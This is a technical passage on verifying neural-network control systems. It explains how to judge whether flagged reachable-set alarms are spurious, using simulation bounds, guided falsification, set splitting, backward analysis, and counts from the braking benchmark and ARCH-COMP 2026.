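Every start has $r_0 \ge 0.864$, so $r$ is at least 0.97 after two steps and keeps growing, while every point in the goal region is within 0.922 of the origin. The state can't be in the goal region after one step either, because $x_1$ is still below −0.96 and the goal requires at least −0.1. No controller could reach the goal in the discretised model, so the violation is not evidence against the network.

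The timing of the controller also matters, as immrax's result for the single pendulum showed. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute the tools' conflicting results on the pendulum and attitude control benchmarks to the difference between continuous and sampled control. For attitude control, however, the results table in the 2026 report lists immrax's outcome as falsified, while the text describes the benchmark as verified and shows no violating trajectory. The verdict under continuous feedback is therefore unclear, although CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified the version with a sampled controller.

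Some searches use a learned model in place of the original system, which is slow to simulate or hard to analyse. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, train a neural network on simulated trajectories to predict the system's state from the initial state, the input signal and the time. They search this network for violations and replay each one on the original model. If the replayed trajectory stays out of the unsafe set, they exclude that counterexample and search again, until they find a real violation or run out of time.

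An engineer could replay only part of a braking violation on a real car, because the start state has a physical meaning but the four numbers that vary each generated image do not correspond to any camera setting.

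## What a search that finds nothing shows

Suppose an analysis flags a cell, and an engineer then simulates thousands of trajectories from it without finding a violation. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. The cell's enclosure touches the unsafe set.
2. All $N$ simulations from the cell stayed safe.
3. Therefore the alarm is false.

The first premise, that the analysis flagged the cell, if anything counts slightly against the conclusion that the alarm is false. A sound analysis flags every cell that contains a violation, so a flagged cell is more likely to contain one than a cell picked at random. The second premise covers only $N$ trajectories, but the alarm is false only if none of the cell's infinitely many trajectories enters the unsafe set. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the search would have found a violation if there were one.

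### The 3/N bound

Let $p$ be the probability that one randomly drawn simulation violates the specification. If the draws are independent, all $N$ of them miss with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

For 5,000 simulations, dividing 3 by the number of simulations gives 0.06%. If $p$ were any larger, fewer than one in twenty such searches would find nothing, so the engineer can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is at most 0.06%. *Missing data as data* calls this the rule of three and credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that detecting no cases of a side effect does not show that the treatment never causes it.

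*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) describes a general version called the holdout method. It tests an estimated reachable set on fresh simulations, counts how many end outside it, and computes the largest error rate still compatible with that count. The same calculation works for a count of unsafe runs. The paper's experiments allow the bound to fail with probability $10^{-9}$. At that level, 5,000 runs that all end inside the set support an upper bound of 0.41% on the error rate.

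The 95% confidence level also applies to each cell separately. For a bound that holds in all 10,000 braking cells at once with 95% confidence, each cell's bound may fail with a probability of at most 0.05/10,000, which raises the limit from 0.06% to 0.24%.

No number of simulations without a violation brings the upper bound on the probability of a violation to zero. If one in a million trajectories from a cell is a violation, 5,000 random simulations will find none 99.5% of the time, and the result will look the same as for a safe cell.

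### A share of what?

In a braking cell, 0.06% of the area is a rectangle of about 1.5 centimetres by 0.007 m/s. With more variables, a share this small can span much more of each variable's range. Suppose a box of starting states has 12 variables, as in a drone model, and every start in the lower half of all 12 ranges leads to a violation. These starts fill $0.5^{12}$, or 0.024%, of the box, and 5,000 random starts would all miss them about 30% of the time.

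The bound also depends on how the engineer draws the samples. A uniform draw treats every part of the cell as equally likely, but real cars may start more often in some parts than in others, so the 0.06% is a share of the cell rather than the probability of a crash.

Disturbances enlarge the space further. Only two of the 954 numbers that can specify a braking violation describe the start. Independent draws explore such a space poorly because they tend to cancel out. Suppose a disturbance pushes the car towards the obstacle at each of the 238 steps by an amount drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The worst sequence totals 238, but the total of a random sequence has a standard deviation of about 9, and the largest total in 5,000 runs is typically around 33. If a crash requires a total of 60, random sampling will practically never find it, even though the specification allows every push involved.

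### One extra cell in the braking benchmark

The braking benchmark is a rare case in which the argument can be checked against the truth. Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 random simulations per cell, found 3,463 unsafe cells, and called the others only "candidate safe cells". Akinwande and colleagues also drew 5,000 samples per cell, but added a targeted search with 4,000 samples and five rounds. They found violations in 3,464 cells and proved all the others safe. The argument was therefore wrong about one of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues had flagged after their search found no violation.

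This is an impressive record for random sampling, but most of the 3,464 cells were easy. Deep inside the unsafe region, where no braking can prevent a crash, every simulation ends in a violation, so one simulation is enough to find it. The difficult cells lie on the border between safe and unsafe starts. If a closer or faster start is always at least as dangerous, this border never turns back along either axis of the grid, so it passes through at most 199 cells. One miss in 199 is therefore a fairer measure of the search than one in 3,464.

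The disturbances were also mild. Cai and colleagues trained the image generator with random numbers that have a standard deviation of 1, but the analysis lets each number vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. Images for the same distance therefore probably differ very little, so the search effectively covers little more than two dimensions. The result supports dense sampling for problems of that kind, but it is weak evidence that the method would work for a drone with 12 state variables or a car in changing weather.

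The extra cell may have come from the targeted search or from luckier random samples. Akinwande and colleagues report that uniform sampling found most failing trajectories in their experiments.

### Corners and guided search

An engineer who knows the system can choose better starts. In a braking cell, the most dangerous start is likely to be the corner with the shortest distance and the highest speed. One simulation from that corner can expose a violation that thousands of random starts miss. A box with $n$ variables has $2^n$ corners, which is only 4 for a braking cell and 4,096 for a drone with 12 variables. But trying every extreme combination of the disturbances as well would take $2^{954}$ runs. The corners are guaranteed to include the worst start only if each variable affects safety in a consistent direction.

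Optimisation-guided search instead uses the result of each run to choose the next. It scores a run by its robustness, a number that is positive if the run satisfies the specification and negative if the run violates it. If the speed must stay below 100, a run that peaks at 97 has a robustness of 3. The search then changes the starting state and the disturbances to try to push the score below zero. S-TaLiRo, a widely used program of this kind, can use simulated annealing, which usually moves towards lower scores but sometimes accepts a higher one to escape a local minimum.

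*NExG* (2022) searches for safety violations in neural network control systems. It picks a state in the unsafe set, finds when an existing trajectory comes closest to it, and adjusts the starting state to bring the trajectory closer. The chosen state may be unreachable, but aiming at it can still lead to a violation elsewhere in the unsafe set. *NeuralExplorer* (2020) trains a network to estimate how the starting state must change to move a later state in a given direction. If the search finds no violation, these estimates can help the designer see why the trajectories stay away from the unsafe set.

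Guided searches can save many simulations. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) learns equations for the system, uses them to plan inputs that might violate the specification, and checks each candidate on the original system. It reports needing orders of magnitude fewer experiments than optimisers that don't model the dynamics.

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, compared random sampling with adversarial sampling, which uses earlier end states to choose new starts. They simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints and measured the largest gap between the true reachable set and the estimate. Their fitted error curves imply that halving this gap multiplies the number of samples by these factors:

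| State variables | Random sampling | Adversarial sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 7 |
| 6 | 27 | 13 |
| 8 | 65 | 23 |

Adversarial sampling needs fewer samples in every case, but its cost also climbs steeply with the number of variables.

The 3/N bound does not apply to a guided search that finds nothing, because each run depends on the previous ones and the runs are therefore not independent. An engineer who wants both a guided search and the bound can run the guided search first and then compute the bound from a fresh random batch.

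### Letting the enclosure direct the search

The enclosure that raised the alarm can also narrow the search. If it touches the unsafe set only between steps 40 and 55, no violation can occur at any other step. If it also tracks how later states depend on the starting states, it can rule out some starting states too. Kochdumper and colleagues compute a set of starting states that are provably safe and search only the remainder. Sampling only the remainder also gives a tighter statistical bound. If the enclosure proves 90% of a cell safe, 5,000 random runs from the other 10% with no violation limit the violating share to 0.06% of that part, or 0.006% of the whole cell.

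Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, built a falsifier on this idea. They test conventional control programs, and the neural network in their loop models the plant. A program with $k$ branches can take $k^H$ different paths over $H$ control steps, far too many to search one by one. RampoNN first computes the range of commands that each branch can produce. It then arranges the paths in a tree and bounds the robustness of all trajectories that share the same first few branches:

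- If the lower bound is above zero, every trajectory in the group is safe, and RampoNN discards the whole subtree.
- If the upper bound is below zero, every trajectory in the group violates the specification.
- If the bounds lie on either side of zero, RampoNN follows the branches further and finally passes the uncertain paths to S-TaLiRo.

The two test systems were a water tank that must not overfill and a car engine with limits on speed and engine revolutions. Tsujio and colleagues varied the horizon from 2 to 10 steps and stopped each run after three hours. RampoNN found the most violations and cut the search time by up to 98.27%. Unguided S-TaLiRo timed out before it found any violations deep in the tree.

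The guidance worked only because the bounds were fairly tight. A version with ReLU networks marked almost every path as uncertain, so it discarded almost nothing, timed out and found no violations. RampoNN instead uses networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials, which are easier to bound. For the largest such engine model, the computed set had about 20 times the volume of a box around sampled states. A ReLU network of the same shape gave about 18,700 times. (The paper's text puts the excess for the Bernstein network at 19%, but its own listed volumes give 1,901%.)

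Tsujio and colleagues also used RampoNN to repair a faulty engine controller. RampoNN found a violation in the first version in 40 seconds and a different one in the second version in about a minute. For the third version, S-TaLiRo searched the few paths that were still uncertain and found nothing, so Tsujio and colleagues treat the repair as confirmed. But they also describe S-TaLiRo as incomplete, meaning that it can miss violations, so finding nothing does not show that those paths are safe. Kundu and colleagues are more careful, because they report a failure when their falsifier runs out of time and draw no conclusion about safety.

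### Accepting the risk or demanding a proof

Researchers who estimate reachable sets from data usually accept a quantified risk. Dietrich and colleagues argue that when only trajectories are available, a probabilistic bound is the strongest possible guarantee. They recommend the holdout method because it gives tight bounds with few assumptions. They do not discuss flagged regions, but the approach also applies to them. If a search of a flagged region finds nothing, an engineer could accept the remaining risk if it is small enough for the application, just as engineers accept small failure rates in brakes and sensors.

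This works only if the samples resemble real use and there are enough of them. A bound of 0.06% still allows up to 600 violations in a million runs. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million clean simulations, which is feasible for a fast model but not for a slow one. The bound is also of little use if conditions change or an attacker chooses the disturbances.

Liu and colleagues set a stricter standard. They point out that a missed region can have a tiny probability and still lie far from every sampled state, which matters when the unsafe set is there. They therefore ask how many samples it takes to come within a distance $r$ of every reachable end state. If all sampled end states are then more than $r$ from the unsafe set, the system is safe at that time, with the stated confidence. The required number grows roughly as

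$$\left(\frac{sR}{r}\right)^n,$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables, $R$ measures the size of the initial set, and $s$ is the most that the system can stretch the distance between two trajectories.

With $s = e \approx 2.7$, $r = R/10$ and 95% confidence, their formula shows that about 163,000 samples are enough in two dimensions. In the worst case, any method based on independent samples needs at least 7.3 million in six dimensions and 46 trillion in twelve. These results cover systems without disturbances and initial sets without sharp corners, so they do not apply directly to the box-shaped cells of the braking benchmark.

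*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) also argues for proofs. It says that statistical methods scale better but give weaker guarantees, and that the number of samples simulation-based methods need grows rapidly with the horizon.

In special cases, a search that finds no violation can prove that a system is safe. *Sampling-Based Resolution-Complete Algorithms for Safety Falsification of Linear Systems* (2008) describes algorithms that explore trajectories at finer and finer resolution until they find a violation or guarantee that none exists. The guarantee holds only for linear systems and a restricted class of inputs.

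The two camps are largely answering different questions. A large, well-designed search can justify using a controller, because that is a decision about risk. But whether an alarm is false depends on every trajectory of the model, including those with almost no chance of turning up in a sample. When a search of a braking cell found nothing, the alarm was probably false. A further search found the one such cell where the alarm was real, but only proofs could show that the others were false.

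## Dismissing an alarm with a tighter proof

To prove that an alarm is false, an engineer can analyse the flagged region again with a method that overestimates the reachable set less. If the new analysis also fails to prove the region safe, the region remains undecided.

The choice of method depends on where the excess comes from. If the bounds on the network are too loose, optimising the slopes of the relaxations or splitting neurons may be enough. Excess from wrapping or lost correlations requires other methods.

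### Splitting the initial set

An analyser can cut the flagged region into smaller boxes and analyse each one separately. If every box is safe, so is the region. A smaller box usually has fewer unstable neurons, and the remainders in the plant's equations shrink with the square of the box's width. Wrapping still multiplies the width at every step, but it starts from a smaller width.

Wrapping largely determines how many pieces the analyser needs. Suppose the region has width $w$ in each of $n$ variables, the true set does not grow, and wrapping multiplies the width of the boxes by $g$ at every step. If the analyser cuts each variable's range into $k$ intervals, a piece starts with width $w/k$ and has width $g^T w/k$ after $T$ steps. To keep this final width at or below $w$, the analyser needs

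$$k \ge g^T, \qquad \text{which makes at least } g^{nT} \text{ pieces.}$$

The turning and shrinking system in the section on wrapping had a growth factor of about 1.13. Over 20 steps, $1.13^{20}$ is about 11.5, so the analyser has to cut each variable's range into 12 intervals. For a system with four variables and the same growth, that makes $12^4 = 20{,}736$ pieces. Over 40 steps, the analyser needs 133 intervals per variable, or about 313 million pieces.

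This estimate is too high if most of the excess comes from curvature, because that part of the excess shrinks faster than the width. It is too low if the system has large disturbances, because the proof for each piece must still cover all of them. In the braking benchmark, for example, splitting a cell narrows the ranges of starting distance and speed but not the ranges of the four numbers that vary each image.

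Tools can save work by splitting some variables more finely than others. Sasaki and colleagues report these numbers of pieces for proofs in the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition:

| Benchmark | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|
| Tora, ReLU controller | 12 pieces, 2.9 s | 240 pieces, 66 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 225 pieces, 67 s | 72 pieces, 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 1,024 pieces, 3,466 s | no proof |

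The quadrotor has 12 state variables, six of which start at exactly zero, so only the other six have ranges to split. CROWN-Reach split the three position ranges into eight intervals each and one velocity range into two, and left the other two velocity ranges whole. This made 1,024 pieces, whereas splitting all six ranges into eight intervals would have made 262,144. Even with the smaller number of pieces running in parallel, the proof took almost an hour.

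JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor correct only for a starting box one hundredth as wide as the original set in each of the six variables. Covering the full set would take $100^6$, or a trillion, such boxes. CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, verified the full set in 33 seconds. The tools differ in more than their set shapes, but the comparison suggests that changing the method can be far faster than splitting the starting set into more boxes.

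### Refining where the alarm occurs

Uniform splitting uses as much computation on steps far from the unsafe set as on steps close to it. Yet an enclosure that far away can be much too large without causing an alarm. Rober and How used this fact to design CARV (constraint-aware refinement for verification).

CARV starts with concrete propagation, which computes each enclosure from the previous one. When an enclosure touches an obstacle, CARV recomputes that enclosure symbolically from an earlier set, bounding several steps at once. It limits the number of steps in each symbolic calculation to keep the computation manageable. If the overlap remains, CARV goes back to the initial set and computes a chain of symbolic jumps, each no longer than the limit, up to the step with the alarm. If either recomputation removes the overlap, CARV returns to concrete steps. Otherwise, it stops without a proof.

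Their main test was the wheeled robot from the first section, which has to pass two round obstacles over 52 steps. Its state consists of two position coordinates and a heading. On the same computer, the methods performed as follows:

| Method | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform splitting | 540 s | proved safe |
| Symbolic propagation from the start | 390 s | out of memory after 40 sets |
| Symbolic jump every 10 steps | 9.7 s | no proof |
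| CARV, jumps of at most 10 steps | 9.3 s | proved safe |

Uniform splitting needed six intervals for each position coordinate and 18 for the heading. That makes 648 pieces and 33,696 set computations over 52 steps. These computations used all 32 gigabytes of the computer's memory. Rober and How found this division by trial and error, and the 540 seconds do not include that search.

CARV used only concrete steps until step 35, when the enclosure touched the second obstacle. The fixed schedule also made symbolic jumps of 10 steps, but two of its enclosures near the end of the run still overlapped an obstacle. The schedule could not add a calculation at those steps because its jumps did not depend on the obstacles.

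Rober and How then varied the limit on the jump length from 6 to 24 steps. The fixed schedule found a proof only at 8, while CARV succeeded at every limit they tested from 8 up. At 6 and 7, wrapping caused both methods to fail, and CARV took longer than usual because it tried every available refinement first.

They also made the problem harder by enlarging the obstacles, whose original radii were 2.2 and 1.6. The fixed schedule failed when both radii grew by 0.002. Uniform splitting, with the same 648 pieces, handled an increase of 0.11. CARV handled 0.20 with jumps of up to 10 steps and 0.29 with jumps of up to 24. The limit for any method that reports its enclosures as boxes is 0.33, so the longer jumps removed most of the avoidable overapproximation.

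### Splitting in mid-trajectory

Splitting the initial set has little effect on excess that arises later. Suppose a set starts 0.1 wide and each step adds 0.1 of excess width. After ten steps it is 1.1 wide. Halving the initial set reduces that width only to 1.05. Halving the set at step 10 instead gives two pieces that are each 0.55 wide, so the bounds on the network and the plant are much tighter in the steps that follow. The analyser then has to prove both pieces safe over the rest of the run.

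Harapanahalli and colleagues use the growth of the boxes to decide when to make such a cut. They prove that the width of a box depends on how fast the closed loop spreads trajectories apart in that region, how wide the piece was at the start, and how loose the bounds on the network are. Their algorithm follows each box for part of a control period and estimates how wide it will be at the end of the period. If the estimate exceeds a preset limit, the algorithm returns to the start of the period and splits the box.

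The algorithm can reuse the larger box's network bounds for the new pieces. These bounds are looser than newly computed ones, but reusing them avoids analysing the network again for every piece. On one benchmark, the method's enclosures were 33% more accurate than those of the best existing splitting algorithms and took a quarter of the time to compute.

CLIPPER, the tool from *Closing the Loop*, can also split the set at any step. After a split, it runs a new concrete analysis from each half to find the ranges over which it must relax the network and the plant. It then uses these tighter relaxations to bound the later states symbolically.

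Akinwande and colleagues tested how much the freedom to split later helps. They ran CLIPPER with splits at any step and with splits of the initial set only, and stopped both versions at 96 pieces:

| Benchmark | Splits at any step | Initial splits only | Ratio of final volumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 108 s | 86 s | 1.4 |
| Attitude control | 2,619 s | 2,272 s | 1.7 |

Allowing splits at any step, rather than only at the start, made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller by volume. The sets have four and six dimensions, so each side of the box was only about 8% shorter on average. The runs also took 15% to 25% longer, and the version with only initial splits could have used that time to analyse more pieces. An 8% reduction in side length can still dismiss an alarm if the enclosure barely touches the unsafe set.

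### Working backwards from the unsafe set

Backward analysis starts from the unsafe set and computes which earlier states could lead there. For a set of states $X$, the possible predecessors are

$$prev(X) = \{\, x : next(x) \cap X \ne \emptyset \,\}.$$

With disturbances, a state belongs to $prev(X)$ if at least one of its successors lies in $X$. Applying $prev$ repeatedly to the unsafe set gives the states that could enter it in one step, two steps and so on. If no initial state is unsafe or belongs to any of the first $k$ of these sets, the system is safe for $k$ steps.

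Backward analysis can dismiss alarms caused by the shape of a forward enclosure. In the robot example from Rober and colleagues described earlier, a convex set around the two possible routes also covers the obstacle between them. However, a box around the states that lead to the obstacle does not touch the robot's initial set, so backward analysis proves the robot safe without enclosing the two routes together.

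Going backwards through a network is difficult. A ReLU neuron with an output of zero could have had any input that was not positive, and many weight matrices have no inverse, so a single command can correspond to infinitely many states. Rober and colleagues avoid inverting the network by working in three steps:

1. They ignore the network and compute a box that contains every state from which some allowed command leads to the target.
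2. They pass this box forwards through the network to bound the commands that the network can actually give there.
3. They keep only the states from which a command within these bounds leads to the target, and enclose them in a smaller box.

The engineer also has to specify which states are physically possible. If the car's speed had no upper bound, the car could reach an obstacle from any distance in one step, so the set of possible predecessors would be unbounded.

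A large box in the first step leads to loose bounds in the second. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* describes a remedy for nonlinear plants, which is to repeat the calculation with each result as the new starting box. This shrank the volume of the five-step backward set to just over a quarter of its original size on the unicycle benchmark and to about 0.5% on attitude control. The results still contain some excess, because boxes and relaxations cause wrapping and looseness in backward analysis too. An overlap between the backward set and the initial set can therefore also be a false alarm.

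### Meeting in the middle

Forward and backward analysis can share the work. FABRIC divides a run of $T$ steps into $F$ forward steps from the initial set and $B$ backward steps from the unsafe set, with $F + B = T$. The system is safe if it passes two checks:

- The forward enclosure misses the unsafe set at every step up to $F$.
- At step $F$, the forward enclosure also misses every state that could enter the unsafe set within $B$ more steps.

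The braking benchmark shows why this can help. Suppose that at some step the forward enclosure contains only cars that are at least 5 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 4 m/s or less. Even with the brakes off, each car loses 0.127 m/s per step, and the fastest one rolls about 3.3 metres before it stops. No command can make it go further, so every car in the enclosure is safe. The analyser therefore does not need to keep bounding the image generator and the controller at each step until the cars stop. This calculation ignores the network, and a backward analysis that includes the network can rule out more states.

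FABRIC's main experiments measured the time saved on problems that forward analysis could also solve. On the 50-step unicycle benchmark, replacing the last three forward steps with backward ones made the safety proof 4 to 7 times as fast. A forward run also proves that the car reaches its goal, but FABRIC needs a separate backward analysis to prove this. With both proofs included, FABRIC was still 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast as forward analysis.

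FABRIC helped less on the other benchmarks. On attitude control, it made the safety proof about 1.7 times as fast, but proving both properties took up to twice as long as forward analysis alone. Tora was so easy that FABRIC lengthened the safety proof from 2 or 3 seconds to between 6 and 9.

### The proofs that settled the braking benchmark

Akinwande and colleagues combined most of these methods in *Stochastic World Models*. For each braking cell where their simulations found no violation, they started with forward analysis, then tightened it by optimising slopes and splitting the cell. If this failed, they tried symbolic analysis over several steps and finally backward analysis.

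A cell can be split into a grid of 2 × 2, 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 pieces, and three difficult cells needed 12 × 12. The forward analysis proves a piece safe once the upper bound on the car's speed reaches zero, and fails if the lower bound on its distance to the obstacle reaches zero first. Backward analysis starts from the enclosure at the last forward step and checks whether cars in it could still hit the obstacle in the remaining time.

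Akinwande and colleagues report which analysis proved each cell safe. They also report that backward analysis accounts for all 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had already verified. Subtracting these gives the number of newly settled cells:

| Analysis | Cells proved safe | Previously inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 2,208 | 2,208 |
| Slope optimisation and refinement | 551 | 551 |
| Symbolic | 3 | 3 |
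| Backward | 3,774 | 1,105 |
| Total | 6,536 | 3,867 |

Backward analysis settled the most cells overall, but forward analysis dismissed twice as many of the earlier alarms. Akinwande and colleagues explain that working backwards is useful because forward bounds loosen as the enclosure grows, so some of the overestimation is inherent in working forwards.

The table does not show how many cells each method could have settled on its own. It credits each method only with the cells it decided in this procedure, and later methods might also have proved the cells that forward analysis settled. Oddly, forward analysis gets no credit for any of the 2,669 cells that the earlier method was able to verify, and Akinwande and colleagues don't explain why.

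Symbolic analysis contributed almost nothing, and the reason has not been determined. It may be partly that symbolic analysis ran only on cells that forward analysis and refinement had failed to settle. Combining steps could also help more in the earlier analysis by Cai and colleagues, because that analysis rounded every set outward to whole cells. CARV's success with symbolic jumps on the wheeled robot suggests that the method's value varies greatly between systems.

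The whole benchmark took 1,043 hours on H100 GPUs. About 1,030 of those hours went to the 3,868 cells that the earlier method had left inconclusive, an average of 16 minutes per cell. The 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had verified took less than 10 hours in total, averaging under 14 seconds each. Cai and colleagues reported 374 GPU-hours for their own analysis but did not specify the hardware, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

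The hardest cells also took up most of the new analysis's running time. It settled more than 80% of the grid in the first 160 hours, and the rest took about 880 more. An engineer with limited time could therefore dismiss many alarms early and leave a small remainder undecided.

Backward analysis was even more important in the colour-image version, for which Akinwande and colleagues trained their own image generator. After 550 GPU-hours, they had proved 4,677 cells safe: 4,216 with backward analysis, 305 with forward analysis, 156 with refinement and none with symbolic analysis. They estimate that settling the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours if computing time follows the same pattern as before.

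These proofs are not claimed to be sound against rounding errors in the library that computes the bounds. The graphics processor computes the bounds with 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. Akinwande and colleagues make the final comparisons with zero in 64-bit arithmetic and record differences between 32-bit and 64-bit results to detect errors.

At a distance of 60 metres, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 4 micrometres apart. A single rounding error is tiny, but each bound depends on very many operations. Rounding is unlikely to overturn a proof with a margin of several centimetres, but it could overturn one with an extremely small margin. To rule this out, the library would have to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up throughout the calculation.

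## How often flagged regions turn out to be spurious

"The rate of false alarms" can mean two different percentages. The false positive rate $f$ is the share of safe regions that an analysis flags, and the spurious share $s$ is the share of flagged regions that are safe. An engineer choosing between tools needs $f$, because it measures how much of a safe system each tool fails to certify. Once a tool has raised an alarm, the engineer needs $s$, the chance that an alarm picked at random is false.

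A tool's false positive rate can differ greatly from the share of its alarms that are false. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 regions contain a real violation, and that a sound tool flags 5% of the safe ones. It flags all 10 violating regions and about 50 of the 990 safe regions, so 83% of its alarms are false even though its false positive rate is 5%.

In general, let $p$ be the share of regions that contain a real violation. A sound analysis flags every one of them. It also flags a share $f$ of the safe regions, which make up $1-p$ of the total. Therefore

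$$s = \frac{(1-p)\,f}{(1-p)\,f + p}.$$

The spurious share depends on how common violations are as well as on the precision of the analysis:

| False positive rate $f$ | $s$ if $p$ = 35% | $s$ if $p$ = 5% | $s$ if $p$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 90% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 16% | 66% | 99% |
| 1% | 2% | 16% | 91% |

If only one region in a thousand contains a violation, about nine out of ten alarms are false even when the tool certifies 99% of the safe regions. A high share of false alarms can therefore mean either that the tool is imprecise or that the controller has few unsafe regions.

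### The braking benchmark

The emergency braking benchmark allows an exact count, because Akinwande and colleagues decided all 10,000 cells after more than a thousand GPU-hours of computation. Of these, 6,536 are safe and 3,464 contain a violation, so $p$ is 34.6%. Cai and colleagues had earlier analysed the same grid in three ways, combining one, two or three control steps before rounding the result to whole cells. The shares below are calculated from the counts in the two papers:

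| Analysis | Verified | Flagged | Flagged but safe | $f$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-step | 0 | 10,000 | 6,536 | 100% | 65% |
| 2-step | 384 | 9,616 | 6,152 | 94% | 64% |
| 3-step | 2,669 | 7,331 | 3,867 | 59% | 53% |
| Forward analysis alone (2026) | 2,208 | 7,792 | 4,328 | 66% | 56% |

The 1-step analysis certified none of the safe cells and the 3-step analysis certified 41%, but the spurious share of flagged cells fell only from 65% to 53%. The 3-step analysis still flagged thousands of safe cells, along with the 3,464 violating cells, which stay flagged however tight the enclosures are. To bring the spurious share below 10% on this grid, an analysis would have to certify about 94% of the safe cells.

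The last row probably overstates the spurious share for forward analysis, because it counts only the cells that Akinwande and colleagues credit to that method. If forward analysis could also have certified the 2,669 cells from the 3-step row, its total would be 4,877 certified cells and its spurious share would be 32%.

Much of $p$ comes from the choice of grid. Under full braking, a car in this model slows by 7.93 m/s every second, so it needs roughly $v^2/15.9$ metres to stop from speed $v$, or 57 metres from 30 m/s. By this calculation, with a small correction for the 0.05-second steps, about 3,300 cells contain a starting state from which no braking command could prevent a collision. The controller can be at fault in only about 160 of the unsafe cells.

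This is also why the number of unsafe cells hardly changes between versions of the benchmark. Akinwande and colleagues found 3,498 in the colour version, which uses a different image generator and distance-estimation network.

If the grid had left out the hopeless cells, $p$ would be about 2%. The 3-step analysis would then have a spurious share of about 96%, although its false positive rate and every remaining enclosure would be the same.

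### The effect of simulating first

Simulation removes real violations from the list of alarms and leaves the false ones. Cai and colleagues' random simulations confirmed that 3,463 of the 7,331 alarms from the 3-step analysis were real violations. All but one of the remaining 3,868 proved false.

The spurious share for the same analysis is therefore 53% before simulation and 99.97% after it. In the formula, simulation cut $p$ from 34.6% to one cell in 6,537, while $f$ stayed at 59%. Anyone who quotes a spurious share for a tool has to say whether a search had already removed the easily confirmed alarms.

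Before the later proofs, the published counts gave only a range. At least 3,463 of the 7,331 flagged cells were real violations, so the spurious share had to lie between 0 and 52.8%. It turned out to be 52.7%, almost at the top. Cai and colleagues also analysed versions in which the controller acts less often or uses a transformer network. For these, their 3-step counts give only an upper limit:

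| Version | Violating cells found | Undecided cells | Spurious share of all flagged cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, 10 Hz | 3,521 | 740 | at most 17% |
| Convolutional network, 5 Hz | 3,617 | 348 | at most 9% |
| Transformer network, 10 Hz | 3,517 | 776 | at most 18% |

(The figures here follow the paper's main text, since its appendix swaps the labels for 5 Hz and 20 Hz.) If these undecided cells resemble those of the 20 Hz version, the true shares are close to the limits.

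The colour version provides a second, partial count. Akinwande and colleagues have analysed 8,178 of its cells and found 4,677 safe, 3,498 violating and three undecided. At least 99.9% of the cells in which the search found no violation were therefore safe.

Forward analysis proved only 305 of these cells safe. On the cells analysed so far, that gives a spurious share of 56%, the same as in the greyscale version, even though the false positive rate is 93% instead of 66%. The shares match partly because the analysis is unfinished. The 1,822 remaining cells all passed the search, so most of them are probably safe. As they are added, $p$ will fall and the spurious share will probably rise.

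### Unknown verdicts in the 2026 competition

The ARCH-COMP tables cover more varied systems but far fewer cases. In the 2026 report, Sasaki and colleagues list 68 verdicts from four tools: 43 verified, 20 falsified and 5 unknown.

| Tool | Unknown instance | Other results for it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Double pendulum, less robust controller | CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified it | False alarm |
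| JuliaReach | Quadrotor | CORA and CROWN-Reach verified it | False alarm |
| CORA | Spacecraft docking | JuliaReach verified a smaller initial set | Undecided |
| JuliaReach | Spacecraft docking | JuliaReach verified a smaller initial set | Undecided |
| CROWN-Reach | Cart-pole | CORA verified a smaller initial set | Undecided |

Both settled cases were false alarms, and no tool has confirmed a violation in the other three. But two cases are very weak evidence of the overall rate, because even if only 22% of alarms were spurious, two independent alarms would both be false one time in twenty.

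The docking benchmark leaves very little room for error. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that depends on its distance from the target:

$$\sqrt{\dot s_x^2 + \dot s_y^2} \;\le\; 0.2 + 2n\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}, \qquad n = 0.001027.$$

Both coordinates start between 70 and 106 metres, and both velocity components start between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s. In the worst corner, the spacecraft is 99 metres away and moves at 0.396 m/s, where the speed limit is 0.403 m/s. An enclosure that overestimates each velocity component by slightly more than 0.005 m/s near that corner touches the unsafe set.

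JuliaReach's proof covers only velocity components up to 0.14 m/s, where the margin is about 0.2 m/s, so it provides little evidence about the fast starts, where a violation would be most likely. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear specification, but that cannot fully explain CORA's difficulty, because its enclosure diverges during the run.

In the cart-pole benchmark, where a cart has to balance a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle can each start up to 0.1 from zero. Both must be within 0.001 of zero from the eighth second to the tenth, so the enclosure has to shrink to a hundredth of its original width in these variables. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the ten-second analysis covers 500 control steps. CORA's proof covers an initial set with 40% of the original width in each of four variables, or 2.6% of the original volume.

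A result from the 2024 competition provides some further evidence that the cart-pole alarm is false. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) describes how a tool called GoTube verified the benchmark for the full initial set. GoTube solves optimisation problems to build a tube that contains all the trajectories with a chosen level of confidence. Because that level was only 90%, the result supports the controller's safety but does not prove it.

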